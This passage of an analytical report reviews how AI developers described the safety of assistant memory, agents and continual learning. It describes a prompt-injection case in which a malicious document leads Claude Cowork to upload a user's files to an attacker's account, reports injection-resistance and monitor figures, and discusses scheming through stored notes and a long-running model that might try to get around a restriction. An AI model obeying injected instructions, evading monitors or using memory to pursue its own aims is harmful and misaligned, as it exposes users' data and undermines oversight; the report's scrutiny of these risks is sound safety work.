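In May 2025 OpenAI also promised that its announcements of incremental ChatGPT updates would explain known limitations. In the dreaming announcement, OpenAI describes the faults of the two earlier designs at some length, but readers have to work out the faults of the new one from its scores. The company could reply that it made the promise in a post about model changes and meant only those, but the distinction matters little to a customer deciding whether to rely on the new memory.

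### Fuller explanations for smaller launches

OpenAI included a paragraph on sensitive information and bias when it tested memory with a small portion of its users. It included nothing similar when it announced dreaming, which it intended for all its consumer plans. Google published its list of mistakes with an optional trial for paying users in the US. It had published no such list for an earlier feature that learned from past chats by default.

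Anthropic reported its safety tests of memory in October 2025, when the feature was only for paying customers and individual subscribers had to switch it on. In August 2026, the company's announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* said memory was on by default for all personal plans, including the free one. It explains how Claude handles sensitive topics and rules out storing government identification numbers, but it reports no new tests. The same release gave Cowork access to the memory used in chat, so a mistaken note could now affect an office task as well as a conversation.

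This pattern could have an innocent explanation. A new kind of feature needs more explaining than an extension of an old one, and a company that has tested a feature on a small group may have good reason to be confident about releasing it widely. That reasoning is weaker if the design changes, and by August 2026 Anthropic had replaced the memory design it tested in October 2025, and OpenAI had replaced the one it launched in 2024.

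Changes like these can greatly affect safety. Bensal and colleagues found that sycophancy depended heavily on what a memory system kept from each conversation, even when the language model was the same. The earlier results therefore may not apply to the new designs. Anthropic and OpenAI may have repeated their tests without announcing it, though either company could have told customers in one sentence of its launch post.

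### What control can and can't do

The most common reassurance in these announcements is that the user is in control. OpenAI used the phrase in 2024 and in both of its 2025 updates, and Microsoft told Copilot's users, "You remain in control." The companies do provide controls, such as lists of memories, off switches and temporary chats. Parents can manage some of the memory settings on linked teenage ChatGPT accounts.

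These tools suit privacy problems well, because the user usually knows what she wants to keep private and can go looking for it.

They do much less about memory's effect on the advice she receives. The user with the business plan can't see the objections her assistant would have raised without its note about encouragement, so nothing prompts her to check her settings.

Google comes closer to solving this by letting Gemini users regenerate a reply without personalisation and compare the two versions. ChatGPT users can do much the same by repeating the question in an unpersonalised temporary chat. But people mostly ask for a second version when they dislike the first, and they are likely to accept a flattering reply. Developers are better placed to make the comparison because they can do it for thousands of questions without waiting for a user to become suspicious.

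### The question nobody addressed

An assistant with memory can influence its own later sessions through the notes it stores. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o covers a related risk, scheming, using a definition from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Under that definition, an AI system schemes if it games its oversight mechanisms to achieve a goal, for instance by influencing the systems that succeed it. However, the card's passage on remembering discusses only the risk of users becoming dependent.

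Anthropic's tests also seem to have been about misuse by users. BGR quotes wording about whether memory could "enable attempts" to bypass safeguards, which more naturally describes people trying to trick Claude. Axios summarised one aim of the tests as making sure that memory wouldn't "attempt to bypass safeguards", which could suggest that Anthropic was testing for misconduct by Claude itself.

OpenAI's omission of the subject in February 2024 is understandable. ChatGPT's memory was a short list of facts that users could read in full, and storing such a list doesn't by itself change what training rewards. The omission was harder to defend by 2026, when software was writing profiles that users could see only in part and Claude was using the same notes for conversations and office work.

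A developer could give a short, useful answer by stating whether any reward in training depends on what happens in a user's later sessions, and whether it trains the model on sessions that begin with the model's own notes. Neither statement would expose personal data. If both answers were no, the developer could fairly say that adding memory had not given the model a new incentive to plan beyond the current session.

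## What safety reasoning came with agents and continual learning?

OpenAI explained the dangers of its agents more fully than those of memory. Agents can make mistakes that are easy to picture and count, such as ordering the wrong groceries or emailing the wrong person. OpenAI published error rates for Operator and ChatGPT agent, which act on websites for the user. It launched ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT's memory switched off so that attackers couldn't steal data from it. Statements about the safety of continual learning are mostly general, because the major assistants still have fixed weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that fixed weights have made safety easier, and much of the industry's testing relies on them.

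### Asking before acting

In all four launches below, the main safeguard for users is that the agent asks before it does something important.

| Agent | Risks named at launch | When it should ask first | Published test figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Harmful requests, mistakes, hidden instructions | Purchases, emails, deletions | Asked in 92% of the cases where it should have |
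| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | The same three | Purchases, emails and other actions with outside effects | 91%, and 99.9 to 100% for the most serious actions |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | Deleted files, misread instructions, hidden instructions | "Significant actions" | None |
| Gemini Spark (May 2026) | None by name | Spending money, sending emails | None |

The first two rows come from system cards and the last two from launch posts, which are usually shorter. Anthropic and Google may have published tests of the underlying models elsewhere, but neither post indicates how often the agent fails to ask.

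OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts risks by who causes them: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a website that tries to hijack the agent. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, and the model made 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that having the model ask users for confirmation cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. If that reduction applied evenly to all errors, one or two per 100 tasks would remain.

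Small failure rates matter more in long runs. Suppose an agent should ask its user ten times during a run, and each time has a 91 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that it asks every time is

0.91^10 = 0.39

At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 0.99. ChatGPT agent reached 99.9 per cent for purchases, high-stakes messages and changes to who can open a file, so the actions most likely to hurt someone were well covered, at least in tests. OpenAI says the 91 per cent figure is an underestimate because many apparent failures were scoring errors.

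Another safeguard, watch mode, paused Operator on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user stopped paying attention. An agent can't answer email overnight under that rule. OpenAI also ran a separate monitor that paused Operator when a screen seemed to contain hidden instructions. It caught 99 per cent of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. That error rate hardly matters for a short errand, but an agent that looks at 300 harmless screens in a run would be paused by mistake about once.

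### ChatGPT agent starts without memory

Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content the model reads, are more dangerous when the model can also act. A recipe page could contain a line telling the agent to look up the user's home address in its memories and type it into a form. The agent would have both the private information and a way to send it out.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with memory disabled. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that this was to reduce the risk of prompt injections that try to extract data from memory, and that OpenAI might revisit the decision. A user whose peanut allergy was saved in ChatGPT's memory therefore had to mention it again when she sent the agent to buy groceries.

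Figures in the same card make the decision look sensible. The table gives the share of attacks that each model resisted while using a visual browser, with OpenAI's o3-based version of Operator as the comparison.

| What the attack tried to do | ChatGPT agent | Operator on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distract the agent with irrelevant instructions | 95% | 89% |
| Extract data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
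| Make the agent fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 75% |

The newer agent was better at ignoring stray instructions but worse at protecting data. It failed a third of the hardest tests, although these measured the model without the monitors and confirmations around it. With memory off, even a well-written attack couldn't reach the user's stored profile, but it could still reach other private data if the user connected accounts such as Google Drive.

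This is the clearest case of a developer making an agent start each session without memory for safety reasons. OpenAI said it switched memory off to prevent theft by outsiders. Doing so also stops an agent from using memory to pursue its own aims across sessions, a risk OpenAI didn't mention.

OpenAI did not make this a rule for all its agents. Its dots, which followed 14 months later, start with ChatGPT's existing memory of the user. Prompt injection was still a problem by then. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*, about the agent in its web browser, calls it an open challenge.

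Anthropic and Google still reset the environments their agents work in. Cowork runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic deletes that environment when the session ends. According to Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026), the business version of Spark also runs each task in a temporary virtual machine, and no data passes between sessions there. These resets delete programs and working files, so a malicious program from one task can't stay in the environment and affect the next. They may not delete notes, because Cowork has shared Claude's memory since August 2026 and users can write standing instructions that apply in every session. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* also warns that isolation doesn't limit what Claude reads or does through the accounts a user has connected.

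### Who should spot an attack?

Anthropic told users in its launch post, *Cowork* (2026), that Claude could delete their files if instructed to, and that Claude might misunderstand an instruction. The company said it had built "sophisticated defenses" against prompt injection, but described the safety of agents as still under development across the industry.

Within days, the security firm PromptArmor showed how an attacker could steal files through Cowork. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, describes a malicious document that tricks Claude into sending the user's files to the attacker's account without further approval from the user. Cowork blocked most outgoing connections but had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers, so the attacker had Claude upload the files there using the attacker's access key.

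Researchers had found the same flaw in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor complained in part that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). Anthropic replied that it recognised the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files.

The firm also objected that Anthropic had passed the risk on to users by telling them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected similarly to Anthropic's advice to watch for suspicious actions. NineTwoThree's *Claude Cowork Safety* quotes him as saying it wasn't fair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users".

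The criticism still applies, because in October 2026 Anthropic's help page still advised people to monitor Claude for signs of prompt injection and held them responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including in scheduled tasks. By then Anthropic had added more protections. In one approval mode, Claude reviews each action for safety before taking it, and in every mode it asks before permanently deleting a file. But if users choose "Skip all approvals", nothing checks Claude's other actions.

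The advice is hardest to follow for scheduled tasks, because they run when nobody is watching. Anthropic recommends starting with simple summaries, reading the results after each run, and not scheduling anything that sends messages, makes purchases or opens sensitive files. These precautions are sensible, but they rule out much of what people would want an agent to do unattended.

At launch, Spark users had to approve every purchase, but Google expects to loosen the agent's limits gradually. Google's Josh Woodward compared the design to "giving a teenager their first debit card", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Google's new AI agent can draft your emails, monitor your inbox*. Google has also built a payment system that would let agents buy things within limits the user sets in advance, so the user would decide once, before knowing what the agent will find.

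### A long-running model that passed its tests

OpenAI found in 2026 that its tests were too short for its newest agents. It had given some staff access to a model trained for long-running work, which had produced a disproof of a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It then restored limited access, according to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026).

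According to OpenAI, persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. A model that keeps going after ten failed attempts might try to get around a restriction on the eleventh, and a test that ends after ten attempts wouldn't show this.

Once people used the model for longer than the tests had lasted, the earlier test results became a poor guide, even without any change to the model's weights. Close monitoring of a small group of users revealed the problem before a public release, which is a good argument for releasing such models in stages.

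OpenAI has since made those stages more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An assistant that learned from use would keep changing after the last review.

### Amodei on fixed weights

In an interview, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Amodei how firmly agents would keep the values their developers had trained into them once millions of agents were interacting, and what would happen when agents learned more continuously. New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) gives the interview's title as *Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?* and its date as 12 February 2026.

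Amodei replied that today's agents don't learn continuously but run on a fixed set of weights. He said they meet so many different situations that many things could go wrong, but each agent is in effect the same person, "so the alignment is a constant thing". Alignment means how well a system's aims match what people intend. He called this constancy one of the things that had made the problem easier so far.

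He said continual learning would have obvious advantages but would "introduce all these new alignment problems". He doubted it was necessary, and suggested that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be one way to make them safe. He was sceptical about international treaties on AI in general, but thought an agreement to avoid one particular path at least didn't seem "dead on arrival".

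In the same month, Amodei guessed in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the difference between how models and people learn "probably doesn't matter". In the same interview, he forecast that continual learning would likely be solved. The forecast and the doubts are compatible, since a company can expect to solve a problem and still think the solution unnecessary or unwise to use. But Amodei spoke of restraint as something for a treaty. In his answer to Douthat, he didn't commit Anthropic to holding back if its rivals go ahead, and he didn't explain what the new alignment problems would be.

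His claim that alignment is constant is true of the weights but less true of behaviour, which also depends on the text in the context window. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that use tools. The researchers gave the same model either biased or neutral memories and scored how far its use of tools got worse in a particular direction. The measure is

Δ = r_b − r_n

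where r_b is the score with biased memories and r_n the score with neutral ones. Subtracting r_n removes any harm that comes merely from having memories in the window. If an agent scored 30 with biased memories and 5 with neutral ones, the drift would be 25.

Every model in the study drifted, and a small share of biased memories produced nearly the full effect. The models drifted partly because memory software often dropped the personal context of a remark and stored the remark as a general rule. A user's wish for the cheapest hotel might then lead the agent to choose the cheapest backup service for her company's files.

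Such a problem is easier to undo when the model's weights are fixed, because the user can delete the notes and get back the model that the developer tested. If a model learns through its weights, its developer could restore an earlier copy, but would lose anything useful the model had learned since then.

### Why a test result describes only one version

A system card reports how one set of weights performed in a series of tests, so when the weights change, somebody has to run the tests again. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator and published an addendum to a system card, although the product kept its name. In tests where an attacker tries to make the agent fetch and send out private data, the old model resisted 58 per cent of attacks and the new one resisted 75 per cent.

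Thorough testing takes much longer than an update. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to Anthropic (2026). Cursor can release a new version of its programming agent every five hours. It tests each version first, but a five-hour cycle leaves no time for weeks of probing by outside experts.

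At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer. She explained that such a model mixes training with testing, which machine learning students are taught is "almost a sin".

Small changes can also slip past a test that developers repeat after every update. Suppose each update makes an agent slightly less likely to ask for confirmation, by 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI's test of Operator had 607 tasks and a result of 92 per cent. The standard error, a measure of how much such a result varies by chance, is roughly

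√(0.92 × 0.08 / 607) = 0.011

or 1.1 points. A fall of 0.2 points is therefore invisible from one version to the next. After 50 updates, which take about ten days at one every five hours, the agent would ask in only 82 per cent of cases. To catch this, the developer has to compare each version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two ways a model could change for the worse as it keeps learning. Further learning could accidentally erase its safety training, just as it erases other skills, or malicious users could feed it data designed to corrupt it. The paper suggests monitoring models after release, but adds that much depends on how continual learning works in practice.

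Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that if several parts of a model learn at once, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more worried about the companies. He warns that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company's own AI system could have dystopian results, and he would rather not see companies offer continual learning to the public under their current incentives.

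*Position* (2026), which favours continual reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that a fixed system is no safer than one that keeps learning. The world changes, so a system that stays the same either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. A system that keeps learning could also adapt to new safety rules without its developer training a replacement from scratch.

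The first part of this argument is sound, because a model with old information can give dangerous advice about a medicine that regulators have since withdrawn. But for an assistant, having people step in is a fairly good option, as the developer can let the model look up current information, or train a new version and test it before release. The argument is stronger for a robot in a changing workplace, which may have to adapt before anyone can retrain it.

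### Which changes require a new assessment?

Anthropic's main safety policy deals with risks of catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
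- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy's four main sections don't mention memory of users or weights that change after release. The first rule would still work fairly well for gradual improvement, because it compares a model with those Anthropic has already analysed, not with last week's version. But it takes effect when Anthropic releases a model, and it's unclear what counts as a release if the model changes every day. The rule also depends on capability, so if a public model became less honest without becoming more capable, the rule wouldn't require a separate analysis, and the change might not be analysed until the next regular report.

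OpenAI's rules for Europe come closer to covering the problem. They are part of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on advanced AI, SB 53. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the European rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. They also require it to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk.

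Under these duties, a changed model counts as the same model with an outdated report. A memory feature could require a revised report if OpenAI itself judged that the feature increased one of the risks the framework covers. The most likely such risk is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI lists alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A single large update could clearly qualify, but it is harder to say when a long series of tiny updates would.

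*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023. It says these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers were building on policies written when a model stayed the same between releases.

Those policies can go out of date quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This rule would suit continual learning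 better, because an assistant that learned from its users without a break would never finish training, and a rule that applied only at the start or end of training would miss most of it. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI systems, which keep changing through retraining, new data and access to more tools, with aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification. Freezing the software makes it easier to reason about its safety.

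### Tests for systems that change in use

Researchers have begun to design tests for such systems. *DriftGuard* (2026) looks for the particular memory that led an agent astray. The method compares two runs of the same task, one with a given memory and one in which the researchers have neutralised it. It then scores two kinds of difference:

- **Action drift:** the agent's next step changes, because it chooses another tool, fills in different details or carries out the steps differently.
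- **Outcome drift:** the rest of the run changes in a way that affects security or the success of the task.

Suppose an agent has a note that the user trusts a certain supplier, and it pays a fake invoice in that supplier's name. If the agent refuses the invoice when the note is removed, the note helped to cause the payment. If it still pays, something else caused the payment. The method doesn't count a memory as harmful if removing it makes things worse.

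*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) argues that updates that are safe separately may be unsafe together, especially when memories, weights, tools and permissions all change, so testing one change at a time isn't enough. For example, a company might let its agent pay routine bills without asking, which is reasonable if the agent has a narrow idea of what is routine. A later note that the user considers all invoices routine would be harmless if the agent always asked before paying. Together, the two changes let the agent pay any invoice without asking.

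The same paper points to a problem with automatic grading. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. If both models change, a steady score may mean that the agent has stayed safe, or that the agent has become less safe while the judge has become more lenient at the same rate. Developers could keep an old judge with fixed weights for comparison, although it may miss new kinds of misconduct. The paper also calls for further tests after a developer corrects a fault, because the fault may return. *SEABench* (2026) is a benchmark for misalignment that arises in agents as they change themselves.

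*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) proposes that people approve each update to a robot rather than each action. This requires a record of what changed and what effect it had, and a standard to judge it by, but existing robot safety standards are written for behaviour that stays fixed after certification. The paper finds changes easier to audit when they are made outside the main weights, for instance in an adapter or a piece of code. Written notes are also easier to audit, provided somebody reads them.

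*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines such as cars and industrial robots, proposes replacing the one-off certificate with a safety argument that remains open to revision. Evidence from daily use could strengthen, weaken or overturn its claims. For an assistant, the claim might be that it asks the user before at least 99 per cent of purchases. Each week's records would either support that figure or give the developer a reason to withdraw the latest update.
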